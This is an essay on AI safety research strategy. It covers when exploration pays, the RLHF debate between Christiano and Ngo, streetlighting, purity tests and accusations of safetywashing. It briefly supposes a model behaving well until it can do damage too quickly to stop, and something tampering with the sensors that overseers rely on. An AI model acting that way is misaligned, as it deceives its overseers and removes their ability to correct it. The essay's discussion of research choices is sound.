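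Suppose a research group can choose between two directions. Direction A has a 10% chance of a useful success each year. Direction B has a 20% chance of being very good, with a 40% chance of success each year, and an 80% chance of being poor, with a 2% chance of success each year. One year's work on B would show which it is. B's chance of success in that first year is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096, slightly below A's 0.10, so a critic who looks only at the coming year will tell the group to choose A.

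That is bad advice over ten years. A group that stays with A expects 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 successes. A group that tries B first expects 0.096 in the first year. It then keeps B if B is good and moves to A if it isn't, so it expects 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16 in each of the remaining nine years, for a total of about 1.54.

All of the gain comes from being able to change course. A group that started on B and never switched would expect 0.96 successes in ten years, fewer than it would expect from A.

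| Years left | Expected successes, A throughout | Expected successes, B first | Chance of at least one, A throughout | Chance of at least one, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 19% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.54 | 65% | 70% |
| 24 | 2.4 | 3.78 | 92% | 93% |

With one year left, A is slightly better because nobody has time to use what the year on B taught them. The last two columns matter if a single success would be enough, as it might be if someone found a method that solved the whole problem. Exploring still helps in that case, but much less, because a group that works on A for long enough will probably succeed anyway.

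### How much time is left

Exploration usually sacrifices more than this. Suppose instead that finding out about B takes three years and produces nothing useful in that time. The group then needs eight years in total to break even, because five years at 0.16 produce as much as eight at 0.10.

People who follow AI disagree widely about whether there are eight years. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports 2050 as its expert panel's median year for artificial general intelligence, provided that it arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding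 definition, and the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Neither date is exactly a deadline for safety research, but the value of exploring depends heavily on the forecast. With two years left, the group never finishes the three-year exploration and loses the 0.2 successes it could have expected from A. With 24 years left, exploring raises the expected number of successes from 2.4 to 3.36. Someone who gives the short forecast a 60% chance and the long one 40% should still explore, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. But if only the first success counts, the three-year exploration is a mistake on either forecast. Even with 24 years left, it lowers the chance of at least one success from 92% to 91%.

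People who disagree about whether to explore may actually disagree about timelines, or about whether safety needs one breakthrough or many contributions. Two people could therefore agree on everything about direction B and still give a newcomer opposite advice.

A field has an advantage over a single group because it can try both directions at once. Suppose that ten groups have two years left, and that a year spent on B would show whether it is better than A but produce nothing else. A single group should choose A. But if one of the ten explores B and tells the others what it found, the ten together can expect 2.5 successes (0.9 in the first year and 1.6 in the second), compared with 2.0 if they all stay with A. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to avoid slow exploration, but a much weaker reason to avoid having a few people explore quickly and share what they find.

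### Spreading researchers over rival methods

That calculation assumed the tenth group working on a research direction adds as much as the first. Usually it adds less, which gives a field another reason to spread its groups across several directions. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

A hypothetical example illustrates his argument. Ten researchers can each choose between two methods for solving one problem. The favoured method has a 50% chance of working with five people and a 55% chance with ten. The rival method has a 30% chance with five people. If all ten choose the favourite, they have a 55% chance of solving the problem. If they split evenly and the methods fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. Yet if each researcher asks only which method is more likely to work, all ten will choose the favourite.

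Kitcher pointed out that selfish motives can help spread scientists across different methods. A scientist who wants credit may prefer the less crowded method, because she would share the credit with fewer people if it worked. But this depends on somebody rewarding success with the neglected method, and on the scientist being able to support herself until that success comes.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models how a scientific community can abandon the better of two methods. Each scientist keeps testing whichever method currently looks better to her, and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everybody hears about it, everybody may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory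 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers largely gave it up after a big study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and took it up again only in the 1980s.

He found that communities in which each scientist hears from only a few others settle on the better method more often, though they take longer. Scientists who start with strong opinions have a similar effect, because they persist through the bad luck. Both help by keeping the community diverse for a while, but the diversity has to end. A community that is both poorly connected and stubborn does badly, because its members may go on disagreeing long after there is enough evidence to settle the question.

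Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model under a wider range of conditions and found that the effect holds only in a narrow part of that range. Less communication helps when the problem is hard to learn about, which in the model means few scientists, small experiments and only a slight difference between the methods. Otherwise a well-connected community is about as accurate and reaches its conclusion sooner. The result therefore doesn't show that a field should always protect its dissenters from the majority, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

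AI safety fits the narrow range in some respects. Few people work on any one direction, and a few months' results say little about its eventual value. But the differences between directions might be huge. More seriously, the scientists in all these models can recognise a success, while people in AI safety disagree about whether a result that one side celebrates has reduced the risk at all. The models also leave out research that makes the world more dangerous. They support keeping several directions open for a time, but they don't show which ones, or that it would be wrong to close one down.

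### Funding that tolerates early failure

The best-known evidence on how funders can encourage exploration comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding research in the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who don't pass it get some time to wind down. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, funds a particular project, and requires convincing preliminary results.

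The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records beforehand. The institute's scientists went on to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

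The extra flops make the result more convincing as evidence about exploration. If the institute had simply chosen better scientists, one would expect more hits and fewer flops. One would expect more of both from people who take larger risks. However, the institute didn't assign the funding at random, and its selectors may have noticed something that isn't in the records. It also gives the scientists it appoints money and prestige as well as patience.

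For AI safety, the study supports giving good researchers several years and judging them at the end, but not giving everybody that freedom. All the scientists in the comparison had already done excellent work, whereas most people who ask for exploratory grants in AI safety have done rather little. The institute also held reviews, which some scientists failed.

### RLHF as a first step

RLHF is the most important example in AI of a method that researchers defended as a first step. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and stands by that decision.

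Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions and train it to favour the ones they judged well. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and because a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was more interested in possible remedies, such as iterated amplification, which combines many copies of a weaker model to handle or judge harder tasks. But most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training a model on expensive human judgments was impractical, and they had no interest in what would go wrong with it later. His remedies all relied on expensive feedback too.

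Christiano gives several reasons for building the basic version first. It is hard to persuade people to work on the deeper failures of a method nobody has tried. Building the method teaches more than arguing about it. A good deal of earlier alignment research would matter only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of human feedback, so finding out whether it did would help people choose what to work on next. This last reason is almost exactly the argument for direction B.

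A strict reviewer could also easily have stopped the work in its early years. A prototype on language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped for a proper version in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He says both schedules were about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and wanted to go beyond RLHF using debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He led the team that finished the first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

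Ngo objects that the next step largely never came. He says the engineering work soon became disconnected from whatever theoretical merits amplification and debate had, and looked much like what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done. He knows of two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising stronger models, and says neither got very far. Anthropic, meanwhile, had AI systems do more and more of the judging, beginning with a method that replaced human feedback with a model's feedback.

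A defender could say that replacing the human judge with a model is the next step, since Christiano lists better feedback from combinations of human and AI work among the improvements he wants. But that replacement doesn't answer Ngo's complaint that nobody developed a principled way for people to verify what the models were doing.

Sam Marks of Anthropic answered that Ngo had the order of research backwards. He argued that researchers have to study the simple baseline to find out what a more complicated method adds. If they went straight to debate and it seemed to work, they wouldn't know whether the debating had helped, because the improvement might have come entirely from the human labels, which RLHF uses too.

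Ngo replied that asking whether an approach works yields very little information, and that he would rather people studied debate the way Darwin studied beetles, because debate is interesting and nobody understands it. This is a difference in taste about science, but it doesn't answer the point about baselines, because a curious person who wants to understand debate also needs to know what happens without it.

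Marks is right about the order, I think most experimenters would agree, but a baseline is useful only if someone later runs the comparison.

 The longer the field went without running it, the less the argument from baselines could excuse.

In a comment that appears to be his, Christiano says the most compelling objection to his work's impact is that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't work very well with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seems to have started working only later. The models of the time were too weak for the next step, which partly explains why it is missing. But this also weakens the case for hurrying with the first step. If nobody could use the results until stronger models arrived, researchers might have waited and spent those years on something else.

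People also disagree about how much harm the exploration did. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and set off a rush of investment. In a comment on Christiano's retrospective, habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he thought was roughly the only difference from GPT-3. He thought RLHF's effect should count as something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano answered that RLHF had made only a modest difference to quality. He thought ChatGPT took off because ordinary people could talk to it easily and hadn't realised how good language models already were. He also thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

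Ngo found this suspect. OpenAI had reported that its labellers preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and Christiano's defence doesn't mention it. Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had probably learned to please those particular labellers. Ngo accepted that correcting for this could greatly reduce the factor of 100, but he still thought Christiano should have discussed the result.

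Christiano's wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the example with directions A and B, trying B first would still beat A if speeding up AI took less than about three years and four months from the field's ten. By this rough standard, his work could be defended even if it sped up AI by much more than he guesses. But the example also assumed that the field would act on what it learned, which Ngo disputes.

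The argument ended closer to agreement than it began. Someone reminded Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about alignment, had praised the follow-up paper, in which Christiano's team used RLHF to train a model to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had predicted that the method would break down if pushed too hard, and had measured how badly it did. Ngo appears to have replied that this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight. That seems a fair verdict on the 2017 decision, but it leaves open whether researchers should have changed course around 2020, when they knew that the basic method worked.

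### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that the whole field has narrowed its focus to the wrong problems. He compares it to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He explains the narrowing with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works for a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate. After the same few months he has some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he is producing something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work improves humanity's chances. If this happens across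 a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth adds that companies select theories in a similar way. If a chief executive wants to build powerful AI quickly, and one safety thinker says this is hopeless while another says it might be acceptable, the executive will adopt the second view as company policy. Individuals also flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that someone or something could tamper with the sensors that people rely on for feedback. She wonders for a few seconds how to do without that feedback, sees no way to start, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason why the easier work is useful.

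His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD, because they know enough mathematics to see how to approach the hard problems. He would let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

The story about Alice and Bob is a good account of how narrowing could happen without anyone deciding on it, but it isn't evidence that it has happened. Wentworth acknowledges that he takes the field's failure as given, and that on his model the easy problems could even be the right ones. One later reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people sensibly working where they can make progress, and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants.

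Another commenter objected to the examples, arguing that theoretical arguments about the worst case don't rule out debate or eliciting latent knowledge, and that people often give up on a design at the first apparent hurdle. If that is right, Alice herself narrowed too early when she left.

One commenter objected by comparing alignment with capabilities research. For years, respectable researchers looked down on simply making neural networks bigger. According to this commenter, many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on how models improve with scale when it came out. At the time, it was unclear whether a model that wrote amusing stories was a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity. The commenter thought interpretability may now be in the same position.

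Wentworth mostly accepted this for interpretability, which he excludes from his criticism. He thought the field was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as it seems to have, so the disagreement here is also partly about time. He didn't accept it for other alignment work, because he thinks the work that spreads most successfully in alignment is bad. But by the commenter's account, the popular work in capabilities was also the wrong work for a long time, and the field succeeded anyway because a few people kept at the unfashionable approach.

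### A reply from a friend of theory

Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise it, was flattered but didn't want it used that way. He shares some of Wentworth's concerns, and he believes that mathematical research on alignment is neglected, tractable and important. But he thinks there are many possible worlds in which theory comes too late or can't deliver, and the ordinary experimental approaches succeed. Where theory does succeed, he expects it to do so by engaging with rather mundane things. He called research on debate and on supervising delegated work vitally important, and thought that demonstrations of alarming behaviour probably influence policy far more than a long conceptual essay does. (He also worried about what blanket dismissals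 do to relations within the field.)

Gietelink Oldenziel quoted Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream but thinks dissenters have to show that their way is better, or simply do the work better. The mainstream approach finds real structures inside real networks. People with beautiful theories can easily fool themselves, and trying to use the theory is one of the main ways to find out whether they have.

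One person who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that experimental work is valuable but argued that theory is now by far the more neglected of the two, so an extra theorist would add more than an extra experimenter. They thought that without serious progress on foundations, the prospects are poor however much experimental work gets done. They added that as the experimental approach takes over, theorists may find it harder to get funding, find recruits, or even hold a coherent discussion among themselves.

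This is Kitcher's argument, and it is much better than Wentworth's. You don't have to show that most of the field's work is worthless to show that the next person should do something else. In the example with ten researchers, the last five added only five percentage points to the favoured method's chance of success, even though the method was good. But a method isn't worth pursuing just because it is neglected. Five people working on a rival method with no chance of success would have added nothing, and the critics of theory think something like this is true of theoretical work.

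### Two ways to narrow a field

Wentworth would reject most experimental work for avoiding the hard problems, while *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* would reject theory for lacking a record of success. Its author respects Christiano but is very sceptical of the mathematical research he took up after RLHF, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often with crude tricks and intuition, and the author expects alignment to go the same way. Each standard sounds reasonable to the people who hold it, but a funder who applied both would have almost nothing left to pay for.

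Under a third standard, researchers should avoid anything that might improve capabilities. Marks thinks many alignment researchers avoid questions about capabilities. He sympathises with their reasons but thinks this makes good science difficult, because studying either alignment or capabilities keeps raising questions about the other. Ngo said he didn't want such restrictions. There is some reason for the standard, given what happened with WebGPT, but following it leaves some questions unasked.

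Critics can therefore narrow a field by refusing to count some work as safety research. But if Wentworth is right about Alice and Bob, a field without critics would narrow too, because money and approval go to whoever has something to show. A physics doctoral student who read his post wanted to help and seemed to be the sort of recruit he was asking for, but the student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded likely to lead to streetlight research.

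The two pressures call for different remedies. Critics can ask for less certainty at the start if they are driving people away from a research direction. But if easy funding is drawing people in, gentler criticism will make things worse, because Bob already gets enough encouragement. He would benefit from someone asking what his results have to do with the problem he set out to solve.

This problem is hardest for funders. One commenter under Wentworth's post observed that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions, and that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a theory. Another pointed out that if good work shows no results for years, nobody can tell whom to fund, and admitted to having no solution. A funder who waits ten years for every researcher will mostly be supporting people who never produce comparable work.

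### When exploration becomes an excuse

The example with two directions suggests a limit to the case for exploration. Trying B was worthwhile because the group could learn which kind of direction it was and would then act on the answer. If no result would make the group leave B, it has chosen the worse direction, even if it calls the choice exploration.

A subtler failure is to misjudge a direction after trying it. Suppose a good direction always looks good after a year, but a poor one also looks good nine times out of ten, because a clever person can get some tangible result out of almost anything. Trying B first then yields about 1.02 expected successes over ten years, against 1.0 for A, so the advantage almost disappears. Bob may be entirely willing to stop, but he is in this situation, where the evidence would nearly always look good even if his direction were poor.

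The excuse can also go out of date. In 2017 people didn't know whether training with human feedback was practical, and finding out was valuable. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have all used RLHF since then, so a researcher who adjusts it for a product today can't use the same argument. Christiano likewise doesn't think that studying or improving RLHF is automatically alignment research, and he wants an argument that the work addresses an important failure. For example, he would like to see work on training models to answer correctly where human overseers can't easily judge the answers. He also says that if the whole approach of learning from human judgments can't work, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF as a first step aren't real.

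Short timelines also limit the case for exploratory research. Someone who expects powerful AI by the end of 2028 can't consistently defend a five-year exploration by saying it will produce useful results before then, though she could defend it as insurance in case she is wrong about the date. She should say which defence she is making, because funders would want only a limited amount of such insurance.

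None of this requires a theorist to publish every few months. Alice published nothing, but she did what exploration requires: she found out that she was getting nowhere and stopped. However, the field lost her understanding of why the problem is hard. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Raemon similarly defended work on problems that are hard to explain or measure, because it at least maps out dead ends. A funder could pay Alice for one more month to write down her dead ends, so that the next person to try the problem doesn't spend half a year repeating them.

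## What purity tests cost and what they protect

A purity test is a rule that withholds standing or support from anyone who falls short of a strict standard, however much good they do otherwise. A funder applies one if she turns down Bob's next grant because he once worked at OpenAI, whatever he did there and whatever he wants to do now. She is applying a standard of quality if she turns it down because his results have no bearing on the problem, or of honesty if he overstates his findings in the application.

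The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask what Bob could do about the refusal. He could get better results or rewrite the application to claim less, but he can't change where he used to work. Harshness doesn't distinguish them, because a journal can reject 95% of papers without applying a purity test. A vegetarian club that admits nearly everyone may still apply one, by expelling a member for eating meat once.

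Some purity tests in AI safety concern conduct, such as taking a job at a company that builds advanced AI or publishing anything that might improve capabilities. Others concern belief, such as whether someone accepts that advanced AI could kill everyone. A third kind concerns motives and way of life. Some people in effective altruism treat frugality and veganism as signs of real altruism because they are hard to fake. An ambitious student who plans to spend his career on alignment, but also wants to be famous and likes nice restaurants, would fail this kind of test.

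Ngo is a strict judge, but in *What just happened?* he argues that tests of this last kind measure the wrong thing. People in the field take donations and sacrifices such as veganism as evidence that somebody can be trusted with power. Ngo says that altruism is different from integrity, and gives Sam Bankman-Fried as a dramatic example. He puts much more weight on whether a person has criticised powerful people when few others would.

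The advantage of purity tests is that they ignore people's reasons for joining an AI company. Almost everyone who joins for the sake of safety has a justification, and Ngo's history shows how easily clever people find one. With a rule against joining, nobody has to judge the justification. Recovering alcoholics likewise refuse every drink because they know what happens when they consider each one on its merits. But the rule also ignores good reasons, and whether that is worth it depends on how common they are.

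### Alice Almost

Sarah Constantin's essay *The Tale of Alice Almost* is about how to treat Alice (a different Alice from Wentworth's), who is in the top 1% of the population for some virtue but has also clearly failed at it. Constantin thinks the right response depends on what you are trying to achieve.

Suppose Alice writes a post telling parents to vaccinate their children and gets a minor fact wrong. Anyone who wants to help the general public should support her. They can quote the true part approvingly, and even sharing the whole post probably does more good than harm.

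When you're trying to improve a small group that already excels, you want people to do better than Alice, who is merely average. You can criticise her in private, or say in public that many members do what she does and explain why it isn't good enough. But you shouldn't express outrage or punish her, because the group has no working rule against it yet. Constantin compares doing so to demanding jail for an act that isn't illegal. If Alice breaks a well-known rule of her community, members should enforce it and can be openly judgemental.

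People who want to leave and form a stricter group have reason to spend most of their time on how the Alices fall short, because they are trying to reach others who already do better and may not know it.

Alice becomes an opponent only when she tries to bring in people with lower standards and you think that would ruin the group. Constantin admits that a group could grow tenfold and improve at the same time, but she doubts that this happens often, because attempts to teach ethics to large numbers of people have gone badly. She also warns that it is harmful to mistake an ally like Alice for an opponent, or to miss a chance to agree with her about how big the group should be.

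A researcher at an AI company might report her results honestly, warn people about the risks and still put one capabilities paper under a safety heading. A campaigner who wants ordinary AI engineers to think about risk at all should hold her up as an example. Someone who wants safety researchers to label their work better should explain what is wrong with the label. The participants in the 2025 argument over Anthropic's fellowship had no agreed rule about how much of a safety paper must concern safety, so it was premature to accuse anyone of breaking one. The critic who rebutted the safety case point by point was instead doing what Constantin recommends.

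A small, strict group can easily see people who run large training programmes as opponents. Whether they are depends on whether training improves people in the way the group cares about. The study of NIH doctors suggests that training changes what researchers work on and how long they keep at it, but it doesn't show that training makes anyone more honest.

A commenter on Constantin's essay pointed out that communities value many virtues at once, and nobody is in the top 0.5% on more than a few. The researcher with the mislabelled paper, for example, may be worse at labelling than her critics but braver. The commenter added that people who praise or shame Alice also consider their own standing, so what they say in public may reveal little about what they think of her.

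### When to accuse

Calling a project safetywashing is a decision under uncertainty, because the critic may be wrong. Suppose she thinks the probability that the project is guilty is p. Let F be the cost of accusing an honest project and M the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. If she accuses, her expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If she keeps quiet, it is p × M. Accusing is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

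If a false accusation and a missed case are equally bad, she needs to be more than 50% sure before making an accusation. She needs to be more than 90% sure if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, and more than 10% sure if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false accusation.

It is easy to overestimate p, because a judge can be right about most projects and still be wrong about many of the ones she accuses. Imagine 100 projects, of which 20 are safetywashing, and a judge who is right 80% of the time about guilty and honest projects alike. She correctly flags 16 of the 20 guilty projects but also flags 16 of the 80 honest ones, so half of the 32 projects she accuses are innocent.

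A second judge helps a lot if the two don't share prejudices and haven't discussed the projects. Both will flag about 13 of the guilty projects and about three of the honest ones, so a project that both flag has an 80% chance of being guilty. If only one flags it, the chance is 20%. The table shows which projects to accuse, depending on how much harm one thinks each kind of mistake does.

| Cost of a missed case, as a multiple of the cost of a false accusation | Certainty needed | With one judge, accuse | With two independent judges, accuse |
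|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 90% | Nobody | Nobody |
| One-half | 67% | Nobody | Projects that both flag |
| 2 | 33% | Projects she flags | Projects that both flag |
| 10 | 9% | Projects she flags | Projects that either flags |
| 20 | 5% | Everybody | Projects that either flags |

Strictness is right in the lower rows of the table. Those rows apply if you think that a misdescribed project can bring dangerous systems forward by months, or that other people will copy whatever one lab gets away with. The rows near the top apply if you think that the typical guilty project only wastes a small grant, or that an accusation will damage an honest researcher's reputation for years. One person could reasonably hold the first view about a project like WebGPT and the second about a student's first paper.

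In the bottom row, where there is only one judge, the formula implies that she should accuse even the projects she thinks are fine if M is large enough, because she will have missed four of the guilty ones. But if a critic accuses everybody, her accusations carry no information, and funders will learn to ignore them. Precaution can therefore be excessive, although some people conclude that it can't be because they think human extinction is at stake.

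That objection applies more widely, because the formula assumes that accusing a guilty project prevents all the harm it would have done. Suppose an accusation prevents only a quarter of it, because the company continues the project and just words its press releases more carefully. If a missed case does three times as much harm as a false accusation, the certainty needed to justify an accusation rises from 25% to about 57%. A critic who can't say what her accusation will change should therefore want better evidence than one advising a funder about a grant.

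The share of projects that are safetywashing matters just as much. If only five in 100 are, the same judge accuses 23, of which 19 are innocent. If 50 are, she accuses 50, of which ten are innocent. Much of the disagreement about whether to suspect AI companies by default is about this share, which nobody has measured. Judges may also be less than 80% accurate on honest work that follows an approach they dislike. If 20 in 100 projects are safetywashing and the judge wrongly flags 40% of the honest ones instead of 20%, two-thirds of the projects she accuses are innocent.

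Someone who accuses others of bad faith can't learn much from how they respond. In *Annoyingly principled people and what befalls them*, Raemon describes a person who keeps pressing an inconvenient norm and eventually makes such accusations. The accused get angry and make the same arguments whether she is right or mistaken.

Critics can reduce F, though, by asking privately first, naming the claim they dispute rather than attacking the character of the person who made it, and withdrawing the charge if it turns out to be wrong. Ngo put his retraction of the charge against Amodei right next to the original sentence. That won't reach everyone who read the first version, but it makes the mistake much less harmful.

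Keeping quiet does harm that is harder to see. When Ngo was preparing *What just happened?*, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and was horrified to find that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was scared of alienating OpenAI. This is only one person's recollection of a single vote, but if many people acted from the same fear, the community will have missed cases and have no record of them.

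### Hotels that hide their good works

A false accusation can also affect people who have only seen others accused. They may stop talking about good work for fear that somebody will call it hypocritical. In environmental marketing this is called greenhushing.

*Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) studied 31 small rural tourism businesses in the Peak District, a national park in England, that had all been audited for an environmental award. The researchers compared what the businesses had told the auditors with what they told customers on their websites, and interviewed owners and managers. The websites mentioned only 30% of the sustainability practices in the audits, and only one website mentioned climate change.

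According to Font and colleagues, the businesses kept quiet to protect themselves from cynical customers who might take their statements for hypocrisy, and from customers who might think a green hotel less competent. They also didn't want to make people feel guilty on holiday. Travindy's *Greenhushing* (2016), a summary of the research for the tourism trade, reports that owners feared sounding preachy and patronising. The owners responded well when the interviewers showed them livelier ways to describe what they did, but few felt confident enough to write like that themselves.

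The study provides evidence that fear of seeming hypocritical was one of several reasons businesses had for not publicising their efforts, but the 30% figure doesn't measure the effect of accusations. An audit covers everything, including loft insulation, and a sensible hotel would leave most of that off its website even if nobody had heard of greenwashing. The study also didn't compare these businesses with ones that felt safe from criticism, and 31 firms in one national park may not resemble firms elsewhere.

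Later writing on the subject adds explanations rather than measurements. Font (2024), in *The impact of the Green Claims Directive for sustainable hospitality*, says that companies fear criticism from anti-green customers as well as environmentally conscious ones. Some of the silence would therefore probably remain even if environmentalists stopped accusing anyone. An article in The Conversation, *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, argues that silence could be as dangerous as greenwashing, because it weakens the wider discussion and businesses miss the chance to change other people's behaviour.

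The same thing could happen in AI safety. If strangers call the paper on reasoning models a fraud, the team may leave out the section on alignment next time, and safety researchers will miss what they could have learned from it. Critics want people to drop safety claims they can't support, but silence does harm when the claims were true, so the effect of an accusation depends on who stops making claims. Honest researchers may well stop first, because they care more about the reproach, while a marketing department can treat criticism as routine. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens. One could count the safety claims in a group's papers for two years before and after a public accusation, have outsiders judge which claims were sound, and compare the group with similar ones that nobody accused.

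### Resentment of the strict

People who hold themselves to a high standard can annoy others without accusing anyone. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) tested this with vegetarians. In the first study, 47 students who ate meat rated the morality of vegetarians and non-vegetarians on a seven-point scale, guessed how most vegetarians would rate both groups, and wrote three words they associated with vegetarians.

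The students rated vegetarians 0.32 of a point more moral than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. Nearly half the students wrote at least one negative word about vegetarians, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (r = −0.52).

That correlation could arise because people who already dislike vegetarians imagine that vegetarians despise them. So the second study, with 255 students, randomised the order of the questions. Some students rated vegetarians straight away, while others first thought about how vegetarians would judge them. Those who thought about it first gave less favourable ratings, averaging 3.79 against 3.62 on a scale where higher numbers are worse. The difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but four questions were enough to produce it,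 without any criticism from an actual vegetarian.

In a follow-up survey of 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians rated it at −0.33. The vegetarians did look down on meat-eaters a little, but much less than the meat-eaters expected.

Minson and Monin also found, unexpectedly, that the students who had just been harsher about vegetarians were, if anything, slightly less keen on eating meat afterwards. Perhaps criticising vegetarians had relieved the threat, so the students no longer needed to defend meat. The difference was marginal until the researchers adjusted for how people had rated vegetarians, and they call the explanation speculative. Still, a critic can be both unpopular and persuasive, so unpopularity alone is weak evidence that she should stop.

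These studies measured American students' opinions, not their behaviour. *Spontaneous verbal descriptions of vegans, non-vegan vegetarians, and omnivores* reviews earlier work and concludes that on balance people view vegetarians and vegans less favourably than meat-eaters, but it also cites studies in which American students and New Zealand adults generally viewed vegetarians positively. The reputation for moralising has some basis. According to another review, *Ideological resistance to veg\*n advocacy*, vegetarians and vegans may look down on meat-eaters more than meat-eaters look down on them.

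The wording of a criticism may matter too. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who cited duty than from one who cited consequences, and rated the first vegan lower. If the same applies to AI researchers, "this paper will help companies build more dangerous systems" should cause less resentment than "no decent person would work there". But the finding comes from a conference poster about vegans, and AI researchers may react differently when their salaries are involved.

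Raemon thinks communities need people who push for norms, even though they are often unpleasant to be around. In his account, such a person notices a real problem and explains it, but the others keep missing the point because taking it seriously would be inconvenient. She correctly senses that they are avoiding it and becomes more hostile, and they respond in kind. She may end up rather extreme about something she was originally right about. Some of these people have told him they would have calmed down if everyone else hadn't treated the problem as if it didn't matter at all. He also warns that other people go through the same process over concerns that never made sense.

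He advises helping early, by saying "this seems bad" before one person has to make the whole argument alone. He also advises admitting when you are ignoring a principle because it is too demanding, instead of inventing a reason why the principle is wrong. A researcher could say, "I know this paper is mostly about capabilities, and I'm publishing it because I need the publication." That would be honest, though it would disappoint a strict critic.

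### Whether to honour people who work at AI companies

The most contentious purity test in the field concerns employment. Its supporters point out that people in effective altruism and AI safety care what their peers think of them. Some became vegan or changed careers partly because people they admired did. They argue that if admiration can draw people into good work, a community that also admires people who speed up dangerous technology is wasting its influence. Members who would avoid a lobbyist for nuclear weapons chat pleasantly at parties with people who sell AI systems, and hardly anybody asks how the job fits with the belief that such systems could kill everyone.

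I think this is a better argument for withholding honour than for shunning anyone. Nobody is entitled to a keynote speech or a flattering podcast interview, so F is small when a community gives one to somebody else, and the community can act on fairly weak suspicion. People who are shunned lose friends and sometimes work, so shunning requires much more certainty.

Opponents reply that if careful people stay away, less careful people will take the jobs, and that the companies' safety teams exist because careful people joined. They also say that the safety community is far too small to shame the whole industry, and that trying to would mostly drive off engineers who might have moved to safety later. The community's size is a sound objection to a boycott, but even a small community can decide whom it admires.

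The test's main weakness is that it treats very different jobs alike. The Anthropic fellow who found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks fails it, and so does an engineer who makes the next model more powerful and never thinks about safety. People who believe that almost any work at such a company speeds up the race will accept that result. Others could use a conditional rule: anyone who takes such a job says in advance what she means to do there and what would make her leave. If she says she will spend two years learning skills and then move to safety research, her friends can give her the benefit of the doubt until then and ask in the third year whether she has moved.

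### A smaller group with more integrity

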